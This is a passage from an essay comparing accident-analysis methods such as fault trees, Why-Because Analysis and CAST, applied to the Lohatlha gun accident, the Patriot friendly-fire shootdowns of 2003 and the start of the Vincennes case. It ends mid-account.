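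The army seems never to have published the board's full report. Lekota had promised parliament that the results would be public, but his spokesman later said the full report was unlikely to be released, according to Mail & Guardian's *Row brews over Lohatla shooting report* (2008). Under a later minister, Lindiwe Sisulu, the ministry cited the incident's sensitivity. The opposition politician Pieter Groenewald then asked why the gun's static safety pins, which limit its firing area, had not held it, according to Politicsweb's *RELEASE LOHATLHA REPORT*. Without the report, outsiders cannot check how the board ruled out software or what it concluded about the end-stops.

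One hint about how the engineers worked comes from *Accident investigation*, a conference poster on the case (Kirsten, 2008), which describes the technical committee's task as investigating a failure that a review board had already identified. This division of work is sensible, but it leaves the committee open to the bias Johnson warns about, in which an early hypothesis decides what people look for.

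### Event chains and the five whys

An event chain is the simplest linear method. The analyst lists what happened in order, with each event leading to the next:

After live firing began at Lohatlha, the gun had a stoppage, which technicians repaired. The link to the gearbox then broke, and the gun swung left. One barrel fired, and its shells hit the crews next to it.

Lekota did not say when the link broke, so where the break belongs in this chain is a guess. The repair looks suspicious because it came just before the swing, and the Mail & Guardian headlined its report *Lohatla gun tragedy followed technical repairs* (2007). The technicians may have moved the selector lever or released the clamp while they worked. It is also possible that the pin had sheared weeks earlier and the repair was irrelevant. The chain gives only the order of events, so an analyst needs a further test to tell whether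 one event caused the next.

The five whys, a technique that Toyota made popular in its factories, adds a simple one. The analyst asks why the harm occurred, then asks why about the answer, and repeats this about five times. Two careful people can apply it to Lohatlha and finish in different places:

| Question | One analyst's answer | Another analyst's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Why did the soldiers die? | A gun fired along the row. | A gun fired along the row. |
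| Why did it fire along the row? | The link broke and the gun swung left. | Nothing stopped the gun from turning that far. |
| Why? | A pin had sheared. | The end-stops were not in place. |
| Why? | Nobody had replaced the pin. | Nobody checked for them before live firing. |
| Why? | The manufacturer had given no guidance on maintenance. | The range rules did not require a check. |

The first column follows the board's findings as Lekota reported them. In the second column, the missing end-stops are Young's allegation, and the last two answers are invented. The problem starts at the second question, which has two good answers although the method allows only one. The analyst's choice between them determines who looks responsible at the end.

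### Fault trees

A fault tree records both answers. The analyst puts the harmful event at the top and asks what could cause it. An AND gate joins causes that must happen together, and an OR gate joins causes when any one of them would be enough. The analyst then breaks down each cause in the same way until the branches reach basic events, such as a broken pin.

Engineers mostly use fault trees to estimate risk before a system runs, and Ladkin names the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Fault Tree Handbook* as the classic text. If the events are independent, two formulas give the probabilities:

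- AND gate: P = P₁ × P₂
- OR gate: P = 1 − (1 − P₁)(1 − P₂), which is close to P₁ + P₂ when both are small

Here is a small example for a gun on a range. All the numbers are invented.

| Basic event | Probability on one day of firing |
|---|---|
| The link to the gearbox breaks | 0.001 |
| The powered drive turns the gun by mistake | 0.0005 |
| The end-stop is missing | 0.1 |
| A fitted end-stop gives way | 0.01 |
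| The gun fires while outside its arc | 0.2 |

The gun starts to swing if the link breaks or the drive malfunctions. If the end-stop is also missing or gives way, the gun leaves its arc. If it also fires, people are in danger.

- Swing: 1 − (0.999 × 0.9995) ≈ 0.0015
- No working end-stop: 1 − (0.9 × 0.99) = 0.109
- Dangerous shot: 0.0015 × 0.109 × 0.2 ≈ 0.000033, or about 1 in 31,000

The analyst can now compare repairs. A link that never broke would reduce the risk to about 1 in 92,000. Making sure the end-stop was always there would reduce it to about 1 in 333,000, even with the original link. With these numbers, it is better to fix the end-stop problem than the link that broke.

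The multiplication is only valid if the events are independent, and neglect tends to cause several failures at once. Suppose a tenth of the guns are poorly maintained. These guns all lack end-stops, and each has a 0.01 chance of breaking its link on a given day. The other guns all have end-stops and never break their links. The averages across all guns are the same as before, but the chance that a gun both lacks an end-stop and breaks its link on a given day is now 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001, ten times what the formula gives.

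After an accident, the probability of the top event no longer matters much, and investigators use the tree to eliminate branches. The public facts about Lohatlha give a tree like this:

- **Shells hit the neighbouring crews** (AND)
  - The crews are within reach: the guns stand in a row, 20 metres apart.
  - The gun points along the row (AND)
    - Something makes it turn, or leaves it free to turn (OR)
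      - The link between the selector lever and the gearbox breaks: the board's finding.
      - The software or the powered drive turns it: ruled out by the board.
      - Exploding ammunition pushes it round: O'Halloran's suggestion.
    - Nothing holds it within its arc (AND)
      - The clamp is off or does not hold: unexplained.
      - The end-stops are missing or fail: missing, according to Young.
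  - The gun fires while it points there (OR)
    - The gunner is still firing.
    - The gun fires without a command.

The board's published finding explains only why the gun could turn. Press reports of Lekota's briefing do not explain what became of the clamp or why the gun fired as it swung. A sheared pin also cannot have been enough by itself, because ten guns had one and apparently only gun 124 turned on its own side. On some of the others, the pin may have sheared without the link separating, but it seems more likely that something else also went wrong on gun 124.

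An OR gate can also record uncertainty about a cause. The handbook chapter *Alternative Causal Analysis Techniques* discusses a 1999 fire aboard the bulk carrier *Nanticoke*, where leaking fuel ignited on either an exhaust manifold or an exposed tap on the engine. A fault tree can show both possibilities until somebody tests them. Some charting methods have no OR gate, so the analyst has to write something vaguer, such as "the port generator".

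### Causal factors charts and Why-Because Analysis

Fault trees are poor at showing time. An events and causal factors chart keeps the order of an event chain and adds the conditions that surrounded each event. The procedure in the handbook, which follows recommendations from NASA and the US Department of Energy, runs roughly as follows:

1. Place the events in a row from left to right and attach the relevant conditions to each.
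2. Extend the chart by asking which barriers should have prevented the harm, and what had changed since things last went well.
3. Apply the but-for test to each item, to separate causes from background.
4. Sort the causes by level of management, to find the ones that threaten future safety.

The second step, looking at barriers and changes, is useful at Lohatlha. The barriers included the clamp and possibly the end-stops. Another battery had done the same exercise two days earlier, and its eight guns had fired 500 to 800 rounds each without trouble. If they were the same eight guns, investigators would want to know what was different about gun 124 on the Friday, and the repair is an obvious candidate.

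These charts take a lot of work, even for a preliminary analysis. They also have no time scale, so an investigator may have to search through dozens of boxes to find out what was happening at a particular moment.

Ladkin's own method, Why-Because Analysis, replaces the intuition in such charts with two explicit tests. One is the counterfactual test, the philosopher David Lewis's version of the but-for test, in which the analyst imagines a world without the proposed cause but otherwise as similar as possible to the real one. If A passes as a cause of B, the analyst draws an arrow from A to B. This continues until every collected fact is in the graph or has failed the test.

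The completeness test then checks whether the analyst has missed any causes of an event B. The listed causes, A₁ to Aₙ, pass if at least one of them would not have occurred had B not occurred. This means that together they must be enough to bring B about.

At Lohatlha, an analyst might begin with "the link broke" as the only cause of "the gun swung out of its arc". This probably passes the counterfactual test, since the board attributed the swing to the broken link. It fails the completeness test if the link could have broken while a clamp or an end-stop still held the gun. The analyst would then have to add a second cause, that nothing else held the gun. If the evidence does not show why, Ladkin allows a labelled assumption. The completeness test is an advantage over the five whys, where an analyst could go from the swing to the pin without noticing that a cause was missing.

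If two faults had each been enough to turn the gun, neither would pass the counterfactual test, because the other fault would still have turned it. The but-for test has the same problem.

### Where the analysis stops

A sheared pin is a hardware fault, but an analyst who keeps asking why soon reaches people.

| Where the analysis stops | Who looks responsible | Obvious remedy |
|---|---|---|
| A pin sheared | Nobody | Replace the pins |
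| The manufacturer did not pass on what it knew | The manufacturer | Make manufacturers report failures |
| Ten guns had sheared pins and nobody had noticed | The army's maintenance staff | Inspect the guns regularly |
| Crews fired live rounds without working end-stops | Whoever set up the range | Fit the end-stops and check them |

Lekota's public account went as far as the second row. He said the deaths were an accident with a mechanical cause and that the manufacturer had kept quiet about an earlier failure. That silence plausibly contributed to the deaths, because a warning would have given the army a reason to look for the sheared pins, and the army found them once it looked. But the public has heard only one side. Oerlikon's local agent did not respond when ITWeb asked for comment after the accident, and in January Lekota did not know whether the company accepted responsibility.

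It is also unclear how much of the gun was Oerlikon's work. South Africa upgraded 48 older guns to this model in 1990, according to Engineering News' *SA air defence artillery to be upgraded by German group*, and Young said Oerlikon played no part in automating the guns because of the arms embargo. If somebody else fitted the pin, Oerlikon would have had less reason to send advice about it. The pin failure abroad suggests that the part belonged to the original design, but the public findings do not settle this.

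The soldiers' union, Sandu, favoured the explanation in the third row. It said the police findings confirmed its concerns about the guns' age and maintenance and implied that the defence department was legally liable. One gun in five had a sheared pin, which suggests that inspections were not thorough. The army said in its defence that nobody had told it what maintenance the guns needed. That may well excuse the technicians, who never received the instructions, but it is a weaker excuse for the army, which had used the guns for 16 years and could have asked.

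Young and Groenewald pointed to the setup of the range. Their argument does not depend on why the gun swung. An end-stop that worked as Young described would have protected the crews whether the cause was a broken pin, a software fault or an explosion, much as the independent circuits on the Therac-20 protected patients from a bug that nobody knew about. The argument's weakness is that no published finding confirms that the end-stops were missing.

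Three descriptions of the pin's failure differed depending on how far back each traced the cause, and all could be right. The board called the failure mechanical, Sandu saw a maintenance problem, and the trade publication Army Technology later wrote that the gun "had suffered a design flaw".

British investigators faced a similar choice after two soldiers died in a tank at the Castlemartin ranges in Wales in 2017. Somebody had fired the gun without a part that seals in hot gas. SHP's *Castlemartin soldier deaths* reports that the coroner named the gun's ability to fire without that part as the "main cause", rather than the mistake of whoever left it out. By the same reasoning, the main cause at Lohatlha would be that the gun could turn on its own side after one pin broke.

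Ladkin's answer is to state a stopping rule in advance. An army that wants to prevent a repeat might stop at the first conditions it can change itself, which would lead it to inspections and end-stops. An analyst who stopped at the first breach of a written procedure might find no culprit at all, because there was apparently no procedure for the pins. One who stopped at the edge of the organisation would arrive at the manufacturer. These rules are all defensible, but they serve different purposes, and the board had several purposes at once. Lekota had asked it to establish the factual cause, any criminal or civil liability, and ways to prevent another accident, according to Mail & Guardian's *Investigation into military accident under way* (2007). It was also an army board investigating the army, though Lekota stressed that Jooste was not "beholden" to anybody. Without the full report, outsiders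 cannot tell which rule the board followed.

### The case for linear methods, and the objections

Speed is a large part of their appeal. Ladkin says that a beginner with the right software can usually produce a passable Why-Because graph within two hours, and that outsiders can learn to read one in minutes. The Lohatlha board reported within about three months. The army had meanwhile stopped firing all its 35 mm anti-aircraft guns, according to a parliamentary reply published by People's Assembly, so it needed an answer soon.

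The methods also give critics specific claims to dispute. Each arrow in a Why-Because graph means that one thing would not have happened without another, and anyone with better evidence can challenge that link without rejecting the rest of the graph. It is much harder to settle whether the army had a poor safety culture.

Most importantly, searching for a root cause identifies something to repair. The board's work led people to find sheared pins in guns that would otherwise have gone back to the range. The board was right to look for a broken part, because dismissing the pin as superficial would have left soldiers in danger.

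Critics usually object that the stopping point is subjective. Defenders can reply that every method has to stop somewhere, including the systems-theoretic ones, and that an explicit rule at least exposes the choice. But this only helps if investigators publish their rules, and they usually don't. The choice of facts is a deeper problem. Ladkin concedes that only the completeness test constrains what goes into a Why-Because Analysis, and that beginners find it hard to extract the right facts from a narrative. Two analysts could therefore apply the same tests correctly and draw different graphs. Researchers have used the Uber crash to study how often this happens.

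Linear methods also tend to pick out things that broke. A sheared pin leaves physical evidence, but an analyst may never think to list a missing end-stop. The British safety charity RoSPA warns that superficial investigations lead to narrow technical "quick fixes". The counterfactual test can cover absences and design errors, since an analyst can ask what would have happened if the gun had had an interlock, but it does not help the analyst think of the interlock in the first place. A CAST analyst would be more likely to think of it, because CAST starts from the requirement that the gun must not fire outside its arc.

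Feedback is even harder to represent, because Ladkin's graphs contain no loops. The army's neglect of the pins may have sustained itself. The army had no warning about the pins, so it did not inspect them. Without inspections it found no sheared pins, which made inspecting them seem unnecessary. An analyst can split this loop into separate years, with each year's missed inspection contributing to the next. The graph would then be accurate, but a reader could easily see only a row of similar omissions and miss that the army had no way of learning that its guns were deteriorating.

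## Treating an accident as a failure of control

The published finding on the Lohatlha gun concerns the part that broke. An investigator could also start from the requirement that a gun must never fire along its own line of guns, and ask whose job it was to enforce that. STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), which Leveson introduced in 2004, is based on this approach.

### Constraints, controllers and process models

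In *CAST Analysis of the Shell Moerdijk Accident*, Leveson describes safety as an emergent property, one that arises from how parts interact. A valve, for example, may be dangerous only when combined with certain other equipment, so reliable parts alone do not make a system safe. Engineers also need safety constraints, or limits on how the whole system may behave. In the invented robot case, the constraint is that the arm must not move while anyone is inside the fence.

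Constraints need controllers to enforce them. A controller can be a person, a program or an organisation. It acts on a process through control actions, such as pressing restart, and receives feedback on the results. It also has a process model, which is its picture of the process's current state. A person keeps this model in memory, while a program stores it in variables.

Many accidents happen because the process model is wrong. The supervisor in the robot case believed that the fenced area was empty, so restarting the arm seemed safe. A working gate switch would have corrected that belief by cutting the power, but the fitter had bypassed it. The Therac-25's software also had a wrong process model. It did not register the operator's correction to the prescription, so it set the magnets for the first version typed. Leveson argues that a wrong process model explains far more than saying that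 a person or program "failed".

Controllers also have controllers above them. A manager controls the supervisor through training and rules, and a regulator controls the company through inspections. Analysts draw these relationships in a control structure diagram. *Taking a mixed-methods approach to collision investigation*, which covers a road collision in Bangladesh, uses solid downward arrows for control and dashed upward arrows for feedback. The most useful finding is often a missing arrow. For example, there is no feedback arrow to a manager who must ensure that inspections happen but never hears whether they did.

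Leveson lists four kinds of unsafe control action:

| Kind | Example with the robot arm |
|---|---|
| Not given when needed | Nobody locks off the power before the technician goes in |
| Given when unsafe | The supervisor restarts the arm with the technician inside |
| Given too early, too late or in the wrong order | The supervisor presses the emergency stop when the arm is already too close |
| Stopped too soon or kept up too long | The control software releases the brake before the arm is at rest |

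The worn brake fits none of these, because the command to stop was correct but the brake could not carry it out. STAMP also covers such failures, as one of several ways a constraint can go unenforced.

### Accidents with nothing broken

On 3 June 2014 a reactor exploded at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, in the Netherlands, while operators were restarting it after maintenance. *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (Leveson, 2026) reconstructs the accident from the Dutch Safety Board's report. The operators warmed the reactor with ethylbenzene, a flammable liquid, which reacted with the catalyst and produced gas. The liquid in a connected vessel rose too high, and an automatic system closed the outlet to the flare to keep liquid out of it. This also trapped the gas. Every protective device had worked as designed, but the pressure rose faster than the relief devices could release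 it, and the reactor burst. The blast hit two people working nearby.

The operators' apparent mistake was adding heat when the reactor was already too hot. They did so because they thought it was warming too slowly. They had no training in start-ups, they expected alarms and pressure swings, and their displays did not show how fast the temperature was rising. Like the plant's designers, they also believed that ethylbenzene could not react with the catalyst. Earlier tests had supported this, but nobody had repeated them after the catalyst's composition changed. The new catalyst had already led to similar incidents at other Shell sites, so an investigator would ask why the news had not reached Moerdijk.

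Software can also cause a loss without any part breaking. Slides published by Japan's Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA) describe the loss of the Mars lander Schiaparelli in 2016. At an altitude of 3.7 kilometres, a motion sensor reached the top of its range, and the computer calculated a negative altitude, as if the lander were underground. The computer then released the parachute and switched off the thrusters. The lander, designed for an impact at 10 kilometres per hour, hit the surface at 300.

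According to the slides, no component failed. That is true of the hardware, but software that accepts a negative altitude during a descent has a fault in its requirements. A fault tree could include this fault as easily as a broken pin. STAMP's advantage is practical, since an analyst who asks what altitude the computer was using will soon find the error, while one who looks for damaged parts may not.

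When a part does break, an analyst using STAMP asks why the system depended on it. Leveson's example is the blowout preventer on the Deepwater Horizon oil rig, which was meant to seal the well in an emergency. It had redundant components so that one failure would not disable it. But managers under pressure to save time and money put off replacing its batteries, and redundancy gives little protection against neglect that affects every component at once.

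### The five steps of CAST

CAST (Causal Analysis based on Systems Theory) is the procedure for applying STAMP after a loss. Leveson's handbook has five steps, which Joel Parker Henderson, in *Causal Analysis based on System Theory (CAST)*, summarises roughly as follows:

1. Define the system and the boundary of the analysis. Describe the loss, the hazard and the constraints that should have prevented it. Record the events without blame, and establish which physical controls existed, which were missing and how the equipment behaved.
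2. Draw the control structure that existed for this type of hazard.
3. For each controller, establish what it contributed, what it believed and why its actions seemed right at the time.
4. Look for problems that run through the whole structure, such as poor communication, economic pressure or gradual change.
5. Recommend improvements, decide who will make them and in what order, and check later whether they worked.

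Analysts also keep a list of unanswered questions as they go.

MIT OpenCourseWare's *Analyzing Accidents and Incidents with CAST* includes an analysis by Paul Nelson, a Comair pilot, of the 2006 crash of Comair flight 5191 at Lexington, Kentucky. The analysis lists physical failures as "None". The crew took off from runway 26, which was too short for the aircraft, instead of runway 22.

Nelson then turns to the crew, who believed they were on runway 22. Construction had changed the route to it, but their chart still showed the old one. It was dark, and the lack of runway lights did not alarm them because they thought lights were out all over the airport.

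To explain why the crew believed this, Nelson has to look at other controllers. The airport had faxed Comair a notice about the construction, but the airline left it out of the flight papers. Comair trusted the airport's recorded broadcast to include the notice, but the control tower omitted it. The air traffic controller, who was short of sleep and handling both tower and radar alone, cleared the flight for take-off without checking which runway it had reached. The airport authority assumed that confused pilots would complain, but had set up no way for them to do so. An event chain could include all of these omissions, but the control structure makes it easier to see that several organisations were relying on the same notice and none had checked whether the crew received it.

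### Lohatlha as a control problem

The public facts support only a partial CAST analysis of the Lohatlha gun accident. The one here is meant as an illustration, and without the army's report, some of its assignments of responsibility are guesses.

The hazard was a loaded gun pointing outside its arc with people in range. Three constraints would each have protected the neighbouring crews:

- The gun must not turn outside its arc.
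- The gun must not fire while it points outside its arc.
- Nobody may stand where a gun outside its arc could hit them.

The public argument about the pin and the end-stops has mostly been about the first constraint. The third constraint is at least as interesting, because the army had placed the crews in a row 20 metres apart. The choice of manual mode also matters, because whoever made it gave up the computer's boundaries and relied more on the clamp.

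In this control structure, commands pass down from the maker to the gun and feedback should pass back up:

| Level | Means of control | Possible unsafe control action | Question the broken pin leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maker | Maintenance instructions and failure warnings | Sent no warning after a pin failed abroad | Was there an agreed way to warn the South African army? |
| Army acquisition and maintenance | Acceptance tests and inspections | Kept the guns in use without checking the pins | Did anyone notice that the maintenance instructions were missing? |
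| Range safety | Layout, permission to fire and orders to stop | Let the repaired gun fire beside occupied positions | Did a repair require a new safety check, and who could halt the whole line? |
| Technicians | Repair and return to service | Returned the gun too early | Did they release the clamp or move the selector lever, and did they test the traverse afterwards? |
| Crew | Aiming, clamping and firing | Kept firing for too long as the gun swung | Could the gunner have noticed and stopped in time? |
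| Gun | Clamp, end-stops and gearbox link | None, because this is the controlled process | Why did nothing hold the barrels once the link had broken? |

The other crews kept firing during the repair, as was normal, which suggests that people on the range saw a stoppage as a problem for one crew and not as a reason to move the neighbouring crews away. That belief may have been reasonable if earlier stoppages had never caused a gun to swing. A CAST analyst would ask whether anyone had examined that belief before the first live firing.

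It is also unclear whether anyone could have stopped the gun from outside. Mail & Guardian's *Female officer tried to stop deadly cannon* (2007) relays a newspaper report that an officer tried and failed. This is weak evidence, because the same newspaper report's account of the burst conflicts with Lekota's. Investigators should still ask where the stop control was and whether using it meant approaching the moving barrels.

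At higher levels of control, the main question is what the army knew about the condition of its guns. The soldiers' union had concerns about the guns' maintenance, but Sowetan does not say when it first made them public. If the union spoke up before the accident, the army received feedback and did not act on it. If it spoke up only afterwards, the army may have had no warning from the union. The two cases call for different remedies, but examining the sheared pin would not distinguish between them.

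The board's recommendations, as Semono reports them, mostly concern the guns and would make the same mechanical failure less likely to recur. The article mentions no recommendation about checks after a repair or the spacing of crews, which could also have protected people from an unforeseen failure.

### AcciMap, HFACS and FRAM

AcciMap, which grew out of the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen's work, places contributing factors on levels and links them with arrows. According to *A review of accident models and incident analysis techniques*, it usually has six levels, which analysts can adapt to the accident. Unlike an arrow in a control structure, an AcciMap arrow means that one factor helped to cause another, so an analyst might draw one from "maker sent no warning" to "army did not inspect the pins". Missing feedback appears only if the analyst thinks to list it as a factor. Frank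 Verschueren applied AcciMap to the Moerdijk explosion in an exercise organised through the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (2018). He found that it encouraged him to look beyond front-line staff to management, but was little help with the sequence of events.

HFACS (the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System) is a set of categories for human error. Wiegmann and Shappell, in *A Human Error Approach to Aviation Accident Analysis*, based it on the psychologist James Reason's idea that accidents happen when weaknesses at several levels of an organisation line up. Its categories cover four levels: unsafe acts, preconditions for those acts, unsafe supervision and organisational influences. Analysts assign each finding to a category, so they can count, for example, how many of a hundred crashes involved poor supervision. The categories fit the actions of technicians and commanders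 much better than they fit a sheared pin or a coding error, and they do not show how one controller's action affected another's beliefs.

FRAM, Erik Hollnagel's Functional Resonance Analysis Method, begins with normal work. The analyst describes each activity, such as repairing a gun, by its input, output, preconditions, resources, timing and controls, and asks how each of these varies from day to day. Small variations can combine and amplify one another until they cause an accident, even if each would have been harmless alone. At Lohatlha, an analyst would compare the fatal repair with ordinary ones. Perhaps technicians usually had more time, or crews usually checked the clamp again even though no rule required it. FRAM is good at revealing such habits, but investigators need to observe routine work or interview people about it, and an accident file may contain little of this information.

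### Objections and replies

A systems analysis has no natural boundary. At Lohatlha, an analyst could continue past the maker to the arms embargo, the defence budget and the politicians who voted for it. Analysts must set a boundary in CAST's first step, and the MIT course advises them to add a controller only if it helps explain an inadequate control they have already identified. This rule excludes irrelevant organisations but sets no stopping point, because each new controller has shortcomings that somebody above it could have prevented. CAST therefore needs a stopping rule as much as a search for a root cause does. Analysts could reasonably stop at the highest organisation that can act on their recommendations.

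*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) argues that an analysis is valid only within its frame, and that a more detailed frame makes people more likely to mistake a completed analysis for a safe system. A diagram of the Lohatlha range with fifty arrows could look complete but leave out the contractor who fitted the pin.

Critics also complain that systems analysis does not rank its findings. *Cholera endemicity as a systems failure* applies CAST to two refugee complexes in Kenya. It reports 37 control flaws, although its categories add up to 35, and makes 22 recommendations without formally ranking them. A county official who could afford to carry out only three would need more guidance. According to the Joint Research Centre's summary, some members of the US National Transportation Safety Board made a similar complaint about the long list of recommendations in a CAST analysis of the Asiana crash at San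 Francisco.

Leveson would probably reply that systemic problems deserve priority because they contribute to many different accidents. Prioritizing them is useful over the long term, but a missing end-stop may be more urgent than a weak safety culture. Analysts set priorities in the last step of CAST, but the method provides no measure for doing so. A fault tree can provide one. In the invented fault tree for the gun, making sure that the end-stop was always present reduced the daily risk from about 1 in 31,000 to 1 in 333,000. An analyst could use CAST to find possible repairs and a fault tree to compare the ones whose effects can be measured.

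The cost is harder to judge. *A hybrid STAMP-fuzzy DEMATEL-ISM approach for analyzing the factors influencing building collapse* criticises STAMP for being slow, demanding expertise and being poorly suited to statistics on large numbers of accidents. In *Engineering a Safer World*, Leveson wrote that experience had shown the approach to be cheaper and easier than existing techniques. Two other participants in the Moerdijk exercise wanted proof of the related claim that CAST yields more useful information. In 2026 Leveson acknowledged that very few scientific studies had compared STPA, the version of the method used before a loss, with HAZOP, the chemical industry's standard hazard analysis. Such comparisons would not show what CAST costs after an accident.

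If CAST does take more work, the extra effort may be worthwhile after nine deaths but wasteful after a minor breakdown. It seems sensible to use fault trees for narrow technical questions but never for organisational ones, as Tanja Heinimaa, another participant in the exercise, suggested.

A more serious objection is that this approach may spread responsibility so widely that nobody bears it. Leveson calls blame "the enemy of safety" and leaves it to the courts, because people who fear punishment hide information. But a CAST report that explains why everyone's actions made sense could leave the families of the nine people killed at Lohatlha feeling that nobody was held accountable.

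The method partly addresses this objection. Leveson assigns responsibility to each controller, treats its available control actions as its authority, and uses feedback to hold it accountable. A careful control structure can therefore show that a particular office had a duty and the power to carry it out, whereas the sheared pin did not identify anyone responsible. The Joint Research Centre's summary also notes that managers can be disturbed to find their own contributions in a CAST analysis when they might have expected only operator error. This suggests that the method can make responsibility more visible as well as spread it.

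CAST does not divide responsibility into shares. *AUDITA* (2026), which proposes a system for recording and attributing harm caused by autonomous machines, distinguishes CAST's explanation of why an accident happened from the account that liability and insurance require of who contributed and how much. It argues that the same evidence can support both. This is plausible, but a court would also need a standard of conduct, which CAST deliberately leaves out.

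Finally, CAST analysts work in hindsight. They try to limit the bias by asking why an action made sense at the time, but they already know which hazard led to the loss. They draw the control structure around that hazard, which makes a missing feedback channel look much more obvious than it did before the accident. The Comair analysis shows how hard this bias is to avoid. The course teaches that listing what people did not do explains nothing, yet its own list of the crew's unsafe actions includes not using the airport signs and not checking the compass heading. The sections on beliefs and context do add an explanation, though some of it is inference. For example, Nelson attributes the pilots' forbidden conversation before take-off partly to stress over the airline's bankruptcy, which is possible but hard to test.

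If engineers used STPA before the accident, investigators can compare the accident with the scenarios on file. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) also proposes this use for AI developers. Henderson's summary gives three possible reasons why the analysis did not prevent the loss: the engineers missed the scenario, they identified it but did not put an effective control in place, or the system changed after they wrote the analysis. Investigators can check each of these against a dated document instead of guessing what people should have foreseen.

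## Weapons cases where software and crew interacted

Investigators at Lohatlha had a broken pin to examine. In two other cases, the radars tracked their targets and the missiles hit them, so investigators had to explain why the crews fired. A US Army Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado in 2003 after its software misidentified the aircraft and the crew accepted the identification. The US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 even though the ship's computers held accurate data about the airliner that contradicted what the crew believed.

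### A Tornado mistaken for a missile

On the night of 22 March 2003, early in the Iraq war, an RAF Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot missile hit it at about 18,000 feet and killed both crew. The findings of the RAF board of inquiry appear in the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004).

The Patriot battery was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. Its computer compared the Tornado's flight path with stored criteria and classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The crew's display showed a missile coming straight at them. The battery sent an IFF (identification friend or foe) signal, which a friendly aircraft should answer automatically with a code, and got no reply. The crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired in self-defence, as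 their rules of engagement allowed.

According to the board, the immediate cause was that a Patriot missile destroyed the aircraft, which explains very little. It also listed eight contributory factors, which included hardware, software, setup and the operators:

| Condition | Category | What the board concluded |
|---|---|---|
| The Tornado's IFF did not answer | Hardware fault | A reply in the encrypted mode would have prevented the engagement |
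| The missile criteria were too broad | Software fault, in the requirements | They should have been "much tauter" and based on the known threat from Iraq |
| The battery had no codes for the unencrypted IFF mode | Setup | This made the accident more probable |
| The battery had no data link to its headquarters | Setup | With a wider picture, the crew would have been more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft |
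| The crew fired within about a minute | Operator | If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft |

By "autonomous" operation, the board meant that the battery had no data link and was working apart from its battalion headquarters because its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States. The term did not refer to how much the computer decided.

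The board inferred the hardware fault by ruling out other causes. Ground crew had tested the encrypted IFF mode before the engines started, and an RAF missile unit that regularly checked departing aircraft logged no fault, but the board found no firm evidence that the Tornado had answered any challenge during the mission. It ruled out external damage and concluded that the navigator had not switched the system off, which left a power failure as the most likely explanation. Investigators also found that some power failures would not trigger a cockpit warning.

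The crew's quick decision to fire passes the but-for test about as well as the IFF fault does, but it is a poor basis for blaming them. The US Army had trained them to react fast, engage early and trust the system, and had given them little practice at spotting false alarms. Waiting could have killed them if the target had been a real missile.

The board looked beyond the crew to doctrine, rules of engagement and air route planning, but its public summary does not identify who chose the missile criteria or who let the battery operate without its data link. Five of the eight factors concerned the US Army's Patriot. For those, the board's published recommendations amount to sending the Americans its report and having British liaison officers follow up. The RAF had more control over its own side, where the head of Strike Command recommended an IFF check after every take-off and a cockpit warning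 for every kind of IFF failure. The ministry said work on the recommendations was under way.

US Central Command, which ran the war, concluded that a failure in the aircraft's IFF transponder led the Patriot to misidentify it, and that the crew had followed existing procedures, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British and American investigators had shared information openly, so their difference in emphasis probably owes more to where each chose to stop tracing causes than to what each knew. In Parliament, the defence minister Ivor Caplin (2004) said that "no single cause was to blame".

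McCarthy's MIT thesis, *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention* (2013), supervised by Leveson, applied CAST to the shootdown and extended the analysis up to the combined headquarters in Qatar. The battery could still talk to its battalion by radio, through a neighbouring battery. McCarthy points out that this relay was too slow for checking a target within a minute, but that headquarters could have used it beforehand to send narrower criteria for the crew to type in. McCarthy also asks why nobody noticed during the mission that the Tornado was not answering IFF challenges. A controller who had noticed could have warned the pilots, who had a procedure for IFF failure but did not know they needed it.

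These are good questions, but McCarthy had only public reports and could not answer them. The thesis calls the choice to let the battery work without its link "a conscious decision", although neither of the official reports it relies on describes anyone making such a decision.

### The F/A-18 and the question of automation

In April 2003 a Patriot missile shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq* names him as Lieutenant Nathan White. Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths* reports that in another incident a Patriot system mistakenly tracked an American fighter, which bombed the radar in response.

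The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US defence secretary, reviewed the Patriot's performance in the war. Its public summary contains little about the F/A-18 specifically, but reports that the system mistook one of the two aircraft for an anti-radiation missile and the other, presumably the F/A-18, for a ballistic missile. The panel warned that there was often too little data to establish the exact causes.

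The panel identified three general weaknesses. The encrypted IFF mode had performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises, and the panel was "puzzled" that nobody had mustered enough support to fix it. Air-defence systems shared too little information, so a battery could be "very much alone". Finally, the Patriot's largely automatic operation suited a heavy missile attack, but not a war with many friendly aircraft in the sky.

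According to the panel's figures, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, and Patriot batteries engaged nine ballistic missiles and two friendly aircraft. The batteries fired at friendly aircraft only about once every 20,000 sorties, yet two of their 11 targets were friendly. When real threats are this rare, a substantial share of the alarms from even a very accurate classifier will be false, and a crew trained to trust it will fire on some of them.

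The panel recommended more operator involvement and control, with new software, displays and training to support it. In the Tornado case, at least, the battery's crew made the decision to fire, so SpaceNews's summary of the finding, that the Patriot had too much autonomy, is only partly right. More control would have helped the crew only if they also had other information to check the computer against. The panel's other recommendations, to fix the IFF problem and improve information sharing, therefore seem just as important.

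### What the *Vincennes* recorded and what its crew believed

On 3 July 1988 the *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when Iran Air Flight 655 took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. About seven minutes later the ship shot down the airliner with two missiles, killing all 290 people on board. The captain, Will Rogers, believed an Iranian F-14 fighter was diving towards the ship.

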